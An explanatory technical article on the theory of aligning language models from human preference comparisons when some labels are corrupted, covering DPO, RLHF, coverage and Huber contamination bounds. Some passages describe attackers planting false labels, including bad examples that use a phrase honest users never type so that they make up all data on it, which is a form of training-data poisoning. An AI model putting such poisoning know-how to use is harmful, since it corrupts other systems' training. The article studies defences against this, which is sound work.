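# Preference-based alignment with corrupted human labels: guarantees under Huber contamination

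## How a policy is learned from human comparisons

Preference-based alignment trains a language model on human judgements of which of two responses is better. Developers usually apply it after pretraining on a large body of text and supervised fine-tuning on sample answers, to make the model more helpful and less harmful. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues noted in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that comparisons are often easier to collect than expert answers. But some of the judgements are bad, because annotators hurry or misread, software records the wrong click, or an attacker plants false labels. Theorists have recently tried to prove how well a model can still do when a fraction of its labels is bad. Their theorems build on the version of the problem without bad labels.

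### One comparison

Each data point starts with a prompt x drawn from a distribution ρ. A language model independently writes two responses, a⁰ and a¹. A person then records a preference label y, which is 1 if a¹ is better and 0 if a⁰ is. *Square χPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses n such data points, all collected before training starts, which makes the problem "offline".

The language model is treated as a policy π, where π(a|x) is the probability that it gives the whole response a to the prompt x. The model that wrote the two responses is the reference policy, π_ref, which is normally the fine-tuned model from which training starts. Public datasets, however, often contain responses from some other model. Rafailov and colleagues address this by first fitting π_ref to the preferred responses, which reduces the mismatch between π_ref and the model that wrote the responses but does not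 remove it.

The Bradley–Terry model connects labels to quality. Each response has a true reward r*(x,a), a number between 0 and R_max that nobody observes, and

P(a¹ beats a⁰ | x) = σ(r*(x,a¹) − r*(x,a⁰)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have rewards 2 and 1, an honest annotator picks the better one with probability σ(1), about 0.73, and the worse one about 27% of the time. A label that contradicts the rewards therefore doesn't prove corruption, which is a large part of why corrupted labels are hard to find.

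Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no label probability, so the data can identify rewards only up to a constant for each prompt. This constant doesn't affect which policy is best. Large reward differences are hard to estimate. A difference of 4 gives a win probability of 98.2% and a difference of 5 gives 99.3%, and telling the two apart takes many labels. For this reason, the error bounds in this field carry a factor that grows exponentially in R_max. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, regard this factor as intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model, and *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) mentions a conjecture that no offline method can avoid it.

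### Two routes from labels to a policy

The older route has two stages and usually goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Write a₊ for the preferred response and a₋ for the rejected one. The developer first fits a reward model r̂ by maximum likelihood, that is, by minimizing the sum of −log σ(r(x,a₊) − r(x,a₋)) over the dataset. Then the developer looks for the policy that maximizes

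E_π[r̂(x,a)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref).

Here E_π is the average over prompts from ρ and responses from π, and KL(π‖π_ref), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average under π of log(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)). The coefficient β > 0 sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from π_ref. A reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) maximizes the objective and must sample new responses from the policy throughout training.

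Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits the policy to the labels in one step. Its derivation starts from the same penalized objective. For any reward r, define the policy

π_r(a|x) = π_ref(a|x)·exp(r(x,a)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum over all responses that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x,a) = β·log(π_r(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) + β·log Z(x).

Substituting this expression for r into the objective gives β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π‖π_r) for a single prompt x. Only the second term depends on the policy π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two arguments are equal, so π_r is the optimal policy for the reward r.

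The rearranged line also works in the other direction. Any policy π is the optimum for some reward, namely β·log(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) plus a constant for each prompt. The part with the logarithm of the ratio is the implicit reward of π. Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, since it runs over every possible text, but Bradley–Terry needs only the difference of two rewards for the same prompt, and there the Z(x) terms cancel. What remains is the DPO loss, the sum over the data of

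−log σ( β·log(π(a₊|x)/π_ref(a₊|x)) − β·log(π(a₋|x)/π_ref(a₋|x)) ).

This is a log loss: minus the logarithm of the probability that the policy implicitly assigns to the observed label.

When β is small, modest reward differences correspond to very large changes in probability. If β = 0.1 and the policy doubles the probability of a₊ and halves that of a₋, the implicit rewards differ by 0.1·log 4, about 0.14, and the predicted win probability is only 0.53. To reach the 0.73 of the earlier example, the policy would have to shift the odds between the two responses by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000.

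The derivation also works with losses other than the log loss. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats reward fitting as binary classification, in which the reward difference predicts the label. Any reasonable classification loss can be used, and replacing the reward difference with the difference of log-ratios turns it into a loss for policies. The logistic loss gives DPO, the hinge loss gives a method called SLiC, and a squared loss on the log-ratios gives IPO.

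### What counts as success, and over which policies

Let J(π) = E_π[r*(x,a)] be the expected true reward of a policy. The suboptimality gap of the learned policy π̂ is J(π*) − J(π̂), where π* is a comparison policy. It need not be the best policy there is: a theorem may hold for any π*, with a bound that is tighter for some choices than for others. The KL penalty plays no part in this J. It is a device of training, and the user cares about the reward. (Some authors do keep the penalty in the objective, which matters for one example below.)

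The learner picks π̂ from a policy class Π, for instance all the policies that one network architecture can express with different weights. A larger class offers more chances to fit the accidents of the sample, and the theorems measure this by log|Π|, the natural logarithm of the number of policies. The logarithm comes from a short argument. Fix one policy and a bounded loss. The chance that the average loss on n comparisons strays from its true mean by more than ε falls roughly like e^(−nε²). For |Π| policies the chances add up to at most |Π|·e^(−nε²). Setting that equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solving for ε gives

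ε ≈ √( log(|Π|/δ) / n ).

A class of a million policies has log|Π| of about 14, and a class of a trillion has about 28, so squaring the size of the class only doubles the data needed.

Classes used in practice are infinite, and the linear case shows what replaces log|Π|. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) studies a linear setting where the reward is an inner product ⟨θ, φ(x,a)⟩. The feature vector φ(x,a) has d entries and is known and fixed (in practice it would be the output of a pretrained model without its last layer), so only θ is learned. Nearby values of θ give nearly the same rewards, so a fine grid of values can approximate all of them. Covering a ball of radius B to precision ε takes on the order of (1 + 2B/ε)^d grid points, whose logarithm is d·log(1 + 2B/ε). For B = 1 and ε = 0.01 this is 5.3·d.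 Up to the logarithmic factor, d therefore replaces log|Π| for a linear class, and Zhu and colleagues get an estimation error of order √((d + log(1/δ))/n).

Alignment in practice trains the whole network, so φ changes along with θ and the linear theorems no longer apply. Guarantees for general function approximation cover an arbitrary class Π, with log|Π| or a covering number in place of d. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has a log|Π| of up to about 11 billion, far above the size of any human preference dataset. The bounds are therefore much more useful for understanding how the error scales with n, coverage and corruption than for predicting its size in a particular training run.

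Realizability is the assumption that, for the chosen β, the policy class Π contains the policy that maximizes the regularized objective under the true reward r*. Huang and colleagues note that, through the implicit reward, this is equivalent to having a reward class that contains r* (up to a constant for each prompt). RLHF and DPO have the same ideal result under realizability, but can differ without it. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) describes DPO as projecting the true reward onto the set of rewards that the policy class can express; if r* lies outside that set, the policy found is unreliable. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) finds that with a good reward class and a deficient policy class, RLHF still reaches the best policy in the class while DPO may not. The guarantees under corruption by Zhou and colleagues, and the sharper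 ones by Weng, He and Zhou in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (2025), assume realizability throughout, which is a strong assumption.

### Coverage

With clean labels and a realizable class, a learner can estimate reward differences accurately on average over response pairs sampled from π_ref. The data contain almost no evidence about responses that π_ref hardly ever generates, so estimates for those responses can take any value the class allows, and a trained policy may well favor them.

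Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, give an example with three responses, of which π_ref produces only the first two. If the implicit rewards of those two are each lowered by 0.1 from their values under the optimal policy, with β = 0.1, their probabilities shrink by a factor of e. The missing 63% goes to the third response, which is absent from the data. The DPO loss doesn't change, because it depends only on the difference between the two implicit rewards. But the objective in the paper includes a KL penalty, so the value of this policy is minus infinity, since π_ref never produces the third response. A real language model gives every text some positive probability, so in practice the problem concerns rare responses rather than impossible ones.

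How far accuracy carries over from π_ref to another policy π follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Let e(x,a) be the error of the estimated reward, with the constants for each prompt removed. Then

E_π|e| = E_ref[(π/π_ref)·|e|] ≤ √(E_ref[(π/π_ref)²]) · √(E_ref[e²]),

where E_ref averages over responses from π_ref. The last factor is the error that the data control. The expectation under the other root equals

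C^π = E_π[π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)],

the concentrability coefficient of π. It is 1 for π_ref itself and grows as π moves towards responses that π_ref neglects.

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, a common one with probability 0.9 under π_ref and a rare one with probability 0.1. A policy that chooses each half the time has C = 0.5·(0.5/0.9) + 0.5·(0.5/0.1), or about 2.8. The table gives C for other policies and for a more uneven π_ref.

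| Policy | C when π_ref = (0.9, 0.1) | C when π_ref = (0.999, 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| π_ref itself | 1 | 1 |
| Always the common response | 1.1 | 1.001 |
| Half and half | 2.8 | 250 |
| Always the rare response | 10 | 1,000 |

In the last column, only about one pair in 500 compares the two responses with each other. Because the error bound scales as √(C/n), competing with the policy that always gives the rare response then takes about a thousand times as many comparisons, for the same precision, as competing with the one that always gives the common response.

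The gap J(π*) − J(π̂) depends on the reward error under both π* and π̂. The bound on the error under π* uses the coefficient C^π*, which is a fixed number. The bound on the error under π̂ uses the coefficient of π̂, which depends on the labels and isn't known in advance. If nothing keeps π̂ near the data, a proof has to use the worst case, the maximum of C^π over all of Π. This is all-policy concentrability, and in the table it is 1,000 even for a learner that only has to match the common response. A guarantee under single-policy concentrability depends on C^π* alone. To get one, an algorithm has to be pessimistic, meaning that it lowers the scores of responses for which there is little evidence.

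DPO is not pessimistic enough, as Huang and colleagues show with an example that has four responses and n comparisons. The reference policy produces a₀ half the time, a₁ and a₂ with probability 1/(2n) each, and a₃ otherwise. The reward of a₀ is 1/2. Either a₁ or a₂ has reward 1, the learner doesn't know which, and everything else has reward 0. With probability about 13%, neither a₁ nor a₂ appears among the 2n sampled responses, and both hypotheses then fit the data equally well. Suppose the learner chooses a₂ when the truth is a₁. It had no hope of matching a₁, whose coefficient is 2n, but it should easily match a₀, whose coefficient is 2. Yet for any β below 1/(2 log n), DPO puts at least as much probability on a₂ as on a₀, so its expected reward falls short of a₀'s by roughly 1/4 or more, however large n is. A larger β avoids this failure but keeps the policy too close to π_ref, and Huang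 and colleagues give a more elaborate construction in which DPO fails for every β. Their algorithm χPO, a variant of DPO with a heavier penalty for leaving π_ref, falls short of a₀ by at most order 1/√n.

Zhu and colleagues had found the same difference in the linear setting. The policy that simply maximizes the fitted reward can have an expected gap of at least 0.1 for every n > 1, while the gap of a pessimistic version shrinks at the √((d + log(1/δ))/n) rate.

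Some dependence on coverage is unavoidable. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites a proof by Rashidinejad and colleagues that, in offline reinforcement learning generally, no algorithm can guarantee anything better than the policy that collected the data if the coefficient of the optimal policy is infinite. Their coefficient uses the largest ratio instead of the average one. For language models, this limits which π* is useful as a comparison. A policy that always gives one particular response of 100 tokens, each with probability 1/2 under π_ref, has C = 2¹⁰⁰, which is too large for any dataset to help. A policy that samples from π_ref but keeps only the best eighth of its responses has C = 8. Offline preference data can therefore support guarantees only for better selection among responses that the reference policy already produces fairly often.

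### The task with corrupted labels

Huber contamination, the central model in this literature, assumes that each of the n labels is drawn with small probability α from an arbitrary distribution instead of the annotator's true distribution. The prompts and responses are unchanged. The corrupted labels are unmarked, and the learner cannot simply filter them out because honest labels also often favour the worse response. The learner must still return a policy π̂ and a bound on J(π*) − J(π̂) that holds with high probability for any corrupting distribution and for a general class Π. The coverage term in the bound must depend only on π*.

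## What Huber contamination assumes about bad labels

The statistician Peter Huber proposed this model in 1964 for the simpler problem of estimating the centre of a normal distribution when a few of the measurements contain gross errors. Each measurement comes from the mixture (1−ε)Φ + εH, where Φ is the normal distribution, ε is a small known number, and H is an unknown distribution that can take any form. The median does much better here than the average, which a single extreme measurement can shift by any amount. Huber's best estimator lies between the two, treating small deviations as the average does and limiting the influence of large ones. Chen, Gao and Ren (2015) point out in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* that an optimal method under this model must both use clean data efficiently and resist outliers.

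Zhou and colleagues carry the model over to preference labels. Label i is an independent draw from

(1−α)·G_i + α·B_i.

G_i is the distribution of honest labels, which gives the label 1 with the true preference probability p_i = P(a¹ beats a⁰ | x). B_i is any other distribution over the two labels. For each example separately, the label is drawn from B_i with probability α and from G_i otherwise.

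A distribution over two labels is described by one number, the probability b_i of answering 1, so an arbitrary distribution allows much less here than it did in Huber's setting. A faulty measurement could be a million, but a bad label is still 0 or 1, so one among a hundred on the same pair moves the average by at most 0.01. For the same reason, though, no bad label stands out the way a thermometer reading of 900 degrees would.

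### The assumptions one by one

Since only the labels go wrong, the concentrability coefficient means the same as it does with clean data.

Huber contamination allows a bad label to depend on the pair being compared, but every pair must have the same chance of getting one. An annotator who always picks the longer response fits the model, with b_i = 1 whenever a¹ is longer. An annotator who picks the worse response on medical questions and answers everything else honestly also fits, if that annotator gets a random share of all the pairs. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response*, call this kind of contamination adaptive, as opposed to oblivious contamination, in which bad labels can't depend on the input.

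α only has to be an upper bound on the contamination rate. Chen and colleagues show that a higher rate allows every distribution that a lower rate allows, because a bad source can answer honestly some of the time. If 3% of the labels on cooking and 10% of those on chemistry come from a bad source, α = 0.1 covers both. It doesn't cover rates of 2% and 40%, even if the average over the dataset is below 10%.

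The coin flip must also be independent of the honest label, so the bad source can't selectively replace the labels that favour the better response. This restriction roughly halves the damage that a given α can do, compared with a stronger adversary that sees the honest labels and chooses which to replace.

The independence assumption fails when bad labels cluster by annotator. Suppose a company hires ten annotators, each with a 10% chance of being hostile, and gives each of them a random tenth of the pairs. Every label then has a 10% chance of being bad. But there is a 35% chance that the company hired no hostile annotators, and a 26% chance that it hired two or more, which would make at least a fifth of the labels bad. Under the Huber model, 10,000 labels at α = 0.1 contain 1,000 bad ones on average, with a standard deviation of only 30. A bound proved for independent labels would therefore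 greatly understate the uncertainty in this company's data. The problem mostly goes away with hundreds of annotators. For labels collected during training, Weng and colleagues also assume that the bad distribution in one round doesn't depend on the other samples.

Finally, α must be below one half. At α = 0.5, a bad source that always contradicts the honest annotators turns their unanimous preference for either response into an even split. The definition by Zhou and colleagues allows α = 0.5, but the later one by Weng and colleagues excludes it.

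### What happens to a single preference probability

Suppose a¹ beats a⁰ with true probability p. The recorded label is 1 with probability

q = (1−α)p + αb,

and since b can be anything from 0 to 1, q can be anything from (1−α)p to (1−α)p + α. This interval always has width α. With α = 0.1 and p = 0.55 it runs from 0.495 to 0.595. At the lower end, the response that most honest annotators prefer loses most of its recorded comparisons.

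Such a reversal is possible whenever (1−α)p < 1/2, or equivalently p < 1/(2(1−α)). Under the Bradley–Terry model, this means the two rewards differ by less than −log(1−2α). The table gives both thresholds and the limit derived in the next subsection.

| α | Majority can reverse if p is below | Reward difference at that p | Largest gap in p that contamination can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.505 | 0.02 | 0.010 |
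| 0.05 | 0.526 | 0.11 | 0.053 |
| 0.1 | 0.556 | 0.22 | 0.111 |
| 0.2 | 0.625 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.714 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| 0.4 | 0.833 | 1.61 | 0.67 |

At 1% contamination, bad labels can reverse only near-ties, and choosing the wrong response in a near-tie does almost no harm. At 40%, a response that five out of six honest annotators prefer can win as few as half of its labeled comparisons.

The contamination rate α is the share of labels that come from the bad source, which can differ from the share that are wrong. For example, α might be 0.1 for a pair where honest annotators prefer the better response with probability p = 0.73. If the bad source always picks the worse response, about 34% of the labels contradict the rewards, and honest annotators produce about 24 of those 34 percentage points. If it always picks the better response, the share falls to about 24%, below the 27% in clean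 data.

### What more labels cannot settle

Two different truths can lead to the same data. Suppose the true probability is either p or some larger p′. The two intervals of possible q overlap if the bottom of the upper one, (1−α)p′, is no higher than the top of the lower one, (1−α)p + α. Rearranged, this is

p′ − p ≤ α/(1−α).

At α = 0.1 the right-hand side is 0.111, so no method can tell a true probability of 0.45 from one of 0.55. The recorded labels are 1 exactly half the time if the true probability is 0.55 and the bad source answers 1 with probability 0.05, and also if the true probability is 0.45 and the bad source answers 1 with probability 0.95. Even a million labels on this pair would not be enough to determine which response is better.

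This is a special case of a result by Chen and colleagues that covers any family of distributions. They measure the distance between two distributions by total variation, the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event, which for binary labels is |p − p′|. Distributions within α/(1−α) of each other can't be told apart under contamination at rate α. In the worst case, every estimator therefore has an error at least of the order of the largest difference in the estimated quantity between two such distributions. Sampling error adds to this. For one pair at α = 0.1, the unavoidable error is half of 0.111, or about 0.056. The standard error for an evenly split pair is already that small after 81 labels, so further labels bring little improvement. Contamination hardly matters while α is below about 1/√n, where n is the number of labels. Among 10,000 labels on one pair, 100 bad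 ones shift the average by at most 0.01, and the standard error is already 0.005.

Similar gaps in probability can correspond to very different gaps in reward. Probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55 correspond to reward differences of −0.2 and 0.2, so choosing the wrong response loses 0.2 in reward. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.99 correspond to reward differences of 2.0 and 4.6. Neither pair can be distinguished at α = 0.1. In the second pair, both probabilities imply the same better response, but not how much better it is, which matters when a policy trades quality on one prompt against quality on another. The sigmoid flattens at large reward differences, which is also why the clean bounds contain a factor exponential in R_max.

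The argument so far considers one pair alone. Real datasets usually have one label per pair and rely on the policy class to connect the pairs, which can help. Diakonikolas and colleagues show how much in a different problem, linear regression with clean Gaussian inputs, where a fixed fraction ε of the numerical responses is bad. There, the error can shrink towards zero as the sample size n grows. Researchers had believed that it could not fall below the order of σε, where σ is the noise level, but the published proof that seemed to confirm this was wrong because its construction also altered the distribution of the inputs. In one dimension, one can get below this supposed limit by discarding all points with small inputs X and running a median regression on the rest. This works because a given shift in the response y changes the estimated slope by less when X is large. If the cutoff grows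 like √(log n), the number of remaining points still grows, and the error shrinks like σ/√(log n), even with ε = 0.1.

The improvement is very slow, though. With p coefficients, the best possible contamination term is of order σε/√(log(nε²/p + e)). At ε = 0.1, halving this term takes about 5,000 data points per coefficient, ignoring constants, and reducing it tenfold takes more than 10⁴⁵. Diakonikolas and colleagues also give formal evidence that no fast algorithm can get below σε in high dimensions.

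Preference labels offer less room for this trick, because a preference probability can't grow without limit as a linear function can. The reasoning about hidden differences still applies. Two reward functions are indistinguishable under Huber contamination if their preference probabilities differ by at most α/(1−α) on every pair that the data might contain. If they differ by more on a noticeable share of the pairs, enough labels will separate them, since no pair can have more than a share α of bad labels. This depends on the same limit applying to every pair, because an attacker who could concentrate the bad labels on those pairs would hide the difference again.

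### Weaker and stronger kinds of corruption

Diakonikolas and colleagues call one contamination model weaker than another if it allows only a subset of the data distributions that the other allows. A guarantee under the stronger model therefore also holds under the weaker one.

Random flipping is a much weaker form of corruption than Huber contamination. If each label is reversed with probability η, an honest probability p of answering 1 becomes (1−η)p + η(1−p). This is Huber contamination with α = η and a bad source that answers 1 with probability 1−p. It is also Huber contamination with α = 2η and a fair coin as the bad source, since half of the coin's answers match what an honest annotator would have said. The first description has the smaller α and so gives the better bound. Random flipping multiplies each probability's distance from one half by 1−2η, so it never reverses a majority when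 η is below one half. With η = 0.1, for example, 0.55 becomes 0.54. Anyone who knows η can undo this shrinkage exactly, and methods for a known flip rate are based on this correction.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) argues that a fixed flip rate is implausible because annotation errors surely depend on what is being annotated. In its model, an annotator first forms an honest preference according to Bradley–Terry, and then an outside cause, such as distraction or malicious editing, reverses the label with probability ε_x, which depends on the example. If the honest preference has probability p, the recorded one has probability (1−ε_x)p + ε_x(1−p). Huber contamination covers this case too if ε_x never exceeds α. But ε_x could be 40% for the hardest fifth of the pairs and 2.5% for the rest. The average would then be 10%, but α would have to be close to 0.4 if some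 of the hard pairs have a clear winner.

Xu and colleagues avoid this worst-case penalty by assuming that ε_x is a logistic function of the lengths of the two responses, how improbable they are under the model, and their implicit rewards. Recovering the honest preferences requires some assumption of this kind, because a recorded probability of 0.6 fits p = 0.6 with no flipping just as well as p = 0.7 with a flip rate of 25%. If the true errors follow a different pattern, the correction can be wrong, whereas a Huber guarantee would still hold for the appropriate α.

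Strong contamination gives the adversary more power than Huber's model does. According to *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023), the adversary knows the original data, the true model and the learning algorithm, and then changes a bounded fraction of the samples. The main difference from Huber's model is that a strong adversary can choose which samples to change. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) describes such an adversary as adding and removing points, while Huber's adversary can only add them. A minor difference is that the number of bad samples in Huber's model is random and has no fixed bound, though it stays near its mean in large datasets.

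An adversary who sees the labels before corrupting them can do more damage than a Huber source, which replaces labels blindly. Suppose one pair has 100 labels and p = 0.55, so about 55 of them favour the better response. A Huber source with α = 0.1 replaces ten labels with votes for the worse response. On average 5.5 of those ten had favoured the better response, so its count falls from 55 to 49.5. The adversary instead picks ten of the 55 and reverses them, which leaves 45. Allowing this selection on every pair widens the interval for q from α to 2α, and the largest gap that corruption can hide grows from α/(1−α) to 2α, or from 0.111 to 0.2. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals* (2024) also distinguishes corruption that only adds probability from corruption that both adds and subtracts it. It notes that the best achievable error rates are nevertheless usually the same across these models,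 so the difference is usually only in the constants.

| Corruption at rate 0.1 | Recorded win rate of the better response when p = 0.55 |
|---|---|
| Random flipping | 0.54 |
| Flips that depend on the example, at most 0.1 each | 0.54 to 0.55 |
| Huber contamination of the labels | 0.495 to 0.595 |
| Reversing a chosen tenth of the labels on each pair | 0.45 to 0.65 |
| Reversing a chosen tenth of all the labels | 0 to 1, if such pairs are less than a tenth of the data |

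Most of the harm in the last row comes from the adversary's freedom to concentrate corruption on particular inputs, rather than from seeing the labels first. Diakonikolas and colleagues also study a model in which the adversary never sees the honest responses, but the contamination rate may vary with the input as long as it averages ε. In their regression problem, this variation alone is enough to bring back the error floor of order σε.

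Huber's own model can apply to whole examples, so that the bad source supplies the prompt and both responses as well as the label. Suppose one kind of prompt makes up 1% of the honest data, and a tenth of all examples are bad. If every bad example has a prompt of this kind, bad examples make up 92% of the data on it (0.1 out of 0.109). If the bad examples instead use a phrase that honest users never type, they make up all of the data containing that phrase. If only labels were contaminated, the bad share would stay near 10% for every kind of prompt, however rare.

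### Which real faults fit

Careless annotators fit the Huber model. If a tenth of the answers come from people who click at random, then α = 0.1 and the bad source is a fair coin, which is the same as flipping each label with probability 0.05. People who always choose the response on the left, or the one with more bullet points, also fit, although random flipping doesn't describe their answers. Recording errors fit if they affect all examples equally often. Hostile annotators fit if there are many annotators and the company assigns pairs to them at random. They can coordinate their answers freely, as long as they can't choose which pairs they see.

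Random assignment therefore helps justify the Huber assumption. If the company instead gives each annotator one topic, a single hostile person can supply every label on that topic, and no α below one half covers this case. The same problem can arise when volunteers pick the conversations they rate, or when a software fault swaps the two responses only in long conversations or only in one language.

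Huber contamination can also cover some habits that all annotators share, even though no particular fraction of the labels is bad. Only the recorded probability q matters, and a habit fits the model if it lowers the probability of either answer by at most a fraction α of its original value. With α = 0.1, a mild shared taste for longer responses that moves the probability of an answer from 0.55 to 0.50 fits, but a popular misconception that moves it from 0.9 to 0.2 does not.

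Even this assumes that somebody can say what the true probability was. In the theorems, r* is the reward that explains the labels of the annotators who count as honest. If all of them prefer a confident falsehood to a hesitant truth, the falsehood has the higher reward by definition, and their labels are not contaminated. An algorithm with a perfect guarantee will then learn to produce confident falsehoods.

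### Disagreement between annotators

How often two annotators disagree on the same pair is the easiest quantity to measure in a preference dataset, but it is not the error rate, because under Bradley–Terry honest annotators often disagree. If each independently chooses the better response with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1−p)². When the two responses' rewards differ by 1, this is 61%, even with no contamination.

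Contamination can either lower or raise agreement. Adding a bad source with α = 0.1 that answers at random lowers agreement on this pair from 61% to 59%. If the source always votes for the better response, agreement rises to 63% instead. A change of a few points in either direction could therefore come from contamination or from a slightly different mix of easy and hard pairs.

People also disagree because they want different things. If half the annotators like short answers and the other half like detailed ones, a short and a detailed answer may each win half the time even though nobody has made a mistake. In the Huber model, this means p = 1/2 and α = 0. Whether a single reward function summarizes such a population well is a serious question, but a separate one from label corruption.

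Comparing annotators with trusted experts helps, provided one allows for disagreement among the experts. On the pair above, two experts disagree 39% of the time. An expert and an ordinary annotator disagree 43% of the time if a tenth of the ordinary labels come from a source that always votes for the worse response. Only the four-point excess is evidence of contamination, and distinguishing it from chance at two standard errors takes about 1,700 comparisons of each kind.

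Test questions with an obvious answer are more efficient. When p is practically 1, honest annotators almost never err, so a 6% failure rate means that α is at least about 6%. α could be higher because bad sources may also answer some test questions correctly, and a hostile annotator who recognizes the test questions will answer all of them correctly.

Labels can occasionally reveal contamination without any outside check, because the Bradley–Terry model constrains how preference rates fit together. Suppose that response a beats b 73% of the time and b beats c 73% of the time. Reward differences add under the model, so a should beat c 88% of the time. If the recorded rate is 80%, and there are enough labels to rule out chance, then reconciling the three rates requires at least about 7% contamination. Another possible explanation is that honest preferences don't follow Bradley–Terry, and the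 labels alone can't distinguish the two. Anyone using a theorem therefore has to assume a value for α, with some help from test questions and from knowing how the labels were produced.

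## What corrupted labels do to standard DPO

DPO cannot mark a label as doubtful, so a wrong label enters its loss in the same way as a right one. Corruption therefore shifts the preference probability that DPO learns for a pair, and more data can't remove this bias. A wrong label on a clear-cut pair also produces a much larger gradient than a right label does. Because all pairs share the same network weights, wrong labels on some pairs also affect predictions about others.

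### Bias

Take a single pair with unlimited labels, and let s be the probability that the policy implicitly gives to the answer 1. If the recorded label is 1 with probability q, the average log loss is

−q·log s − (1−q)·log(1−s).

This is smallest at s = q. An unrestricted policy therefore learns the recorded probability q, whatever the true probability p is. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) reaches the same conclusion by rewriting the DPO loss as a constant plus the KL divergence between the contaminated label distribution and the model's predictions.

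To produce s = q, the difference between the two implicit rewards has to equal log(q/(1−q)), the log-odds of q. An implicit reward is β times a log-ratio, so the policy's odds between the two responses are the reference policy's odds multiplied by

(q/(1−q))^(1/β).

At β = 0.1 the exponent is 10, so small errors in q cause large changes in the policy. The table assumes α = 0.1 and a bad source that always picks the worse response. The last two columns give the factor by which DPO multiplies the reference odds in favour of the better response.

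| True p | Recorded q | True log-odds | Learned log-odds | Factor with clean labels | Factor with contaminated labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.495 | 0.20 | −0.02 | 7.4 | 0.82 |
| 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 4,800 | 205 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 2.20 | 1.45 | 3.5 billion | 2.0 million |
| 0.99 | 0.891 | 4.60 | 2.10 | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 1.3 billion |

Suppose the reference policy writes the two responses equally often. At p = 0.55, the policy trained on clean labels then chooses the better response 88% of the time, while the policy trained on contaminated labels chooses it 45% of the time. At p = 0.9, both policies choose the better response practically always, so the 1,760-fold reduction in the odds of choosing it does no harm.

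Contamination does harm if the reference policy strongly favours the worse response, which easily happens with long texts. If the better response is 27 tokens longer and each extra token has probability 1/2 under π_ref, it starts out about 130 million times less probable than the worse one. Clean labels at p = 0.9 would still make the policy choose the better response 96% of the time, but contaminated labels reduce that to 1.5%.

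When the bad source always contradicts the honest annotators, q can't exceed 0.9, so the learned reward difference can't exceed log 9, or 2.20. This compresses large differences. If one response loses to a good one 99% of the time and another loses to it 99.99% of the time, their true rewards are 4.6 and 9.2 lower than the good one's, but DPO learns differences of 2.1 and 2.2. It therefore gives a poor answer and a disastrous one almost the same implicit reward.

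The bias can also create a preference where there was none. If two responses are equally good and a tenth of the labels come from people who always pick the longer response, q is 0.55, and the policy learns a 7.4-fold preference for the longer response.

Random flipping does less damage. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) point out in *Provably Robust DPO* that it also biases the log-odds. For close pairs, it only multiplies the log-odds by about 1−2η. Flipping 30% of the labels therefore affects these pairs roughly like multiplying β by 2.5, which keeps the policy closer to the reference policy.

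Changing the loss doesn't necessarily remove the bias. A loss is proper if its average is smallest when the predicted probability s equals the actual label frequency q. The log loss and the square loss on probabilities are both proper. The average square loss is q(1−s)² + (1−q)s², whose derivative is 2(s−q), so its minimum is at s = q. With unlimited data and an unrestricted policy, training with either loss gives the same wrong probability. A bounded proper loss can therefore help only with the influence of single labels and with spillover.

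### The pull of a single wrong label

Let m be the margin of an example, meaning the implicit reward of the recorded winner a₊ minus that of the recorded loser a₋. The gradient of the DPO loss on this example, in the form that Chowdhury and colleagues give, is

−β·σ(−m)·( ∇log π(a₊|x) − ∇log π(a₋|x) ).

Each gradient descent step raises the probability of the recorded winner relative to the recorded loser. A wrong label swaps a₊ and a₋, which reverses the direction of the step. The size of the step depends on the weight σ(−m), the probability the policy gives to the opposite label. This weight is close to 1 when the policy confidently disagrees with the label and close to 0 when it confidently agrees.

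At the start of training, the policy equals the reference policy, so every margin is 0 and every label has weight 1/2. Suppose the policy then learns a reward difference of 3 on a group of pairs with an obvious winner. A right label now has weight 0.05, and a wrong one has weight 0.95, about twenty times as much. If a tenth of the labels in this group are wrong, their share of the total weight rises from a tenth at the start of training to 69% at this point. Training then pushes the reward difference back down to 2.20, the log-odds of 90%, where the total weights of the right and wrong labels are equal. This balance point determines the bias on each pair.

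The weight never exceeds 1, but the log loss, −log σ(m), has no upper limit and is about |m| when the policy strongly contradicts a label. Suppose the policy has learned a reward difference of 10 on 1,000 obvious pairs, 10 of which are labelled wrongly. The wrong labels contribute 100 to the total loss, and the other 990 contribute 0.05 between them. Lowering all the reward differences to 4.6 would reduce the total from 100 to 56, so the log loss strongly favours weakening 990 correct predictions to accommodate ten wrong labels. Under the square loss over probability, the same change reduces the total only from 10 to 9.9, so the policy is pushed only weakly towards the minimum, although it is in the same place.

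Fujisawa and colleagues prove that, under DPO, a flipped label's influence on the fitted parameters approaches a nonzero constant as the policy's disagreement with the label grows without bound. Even the most implausible label therefore still affects the fitted parameters.

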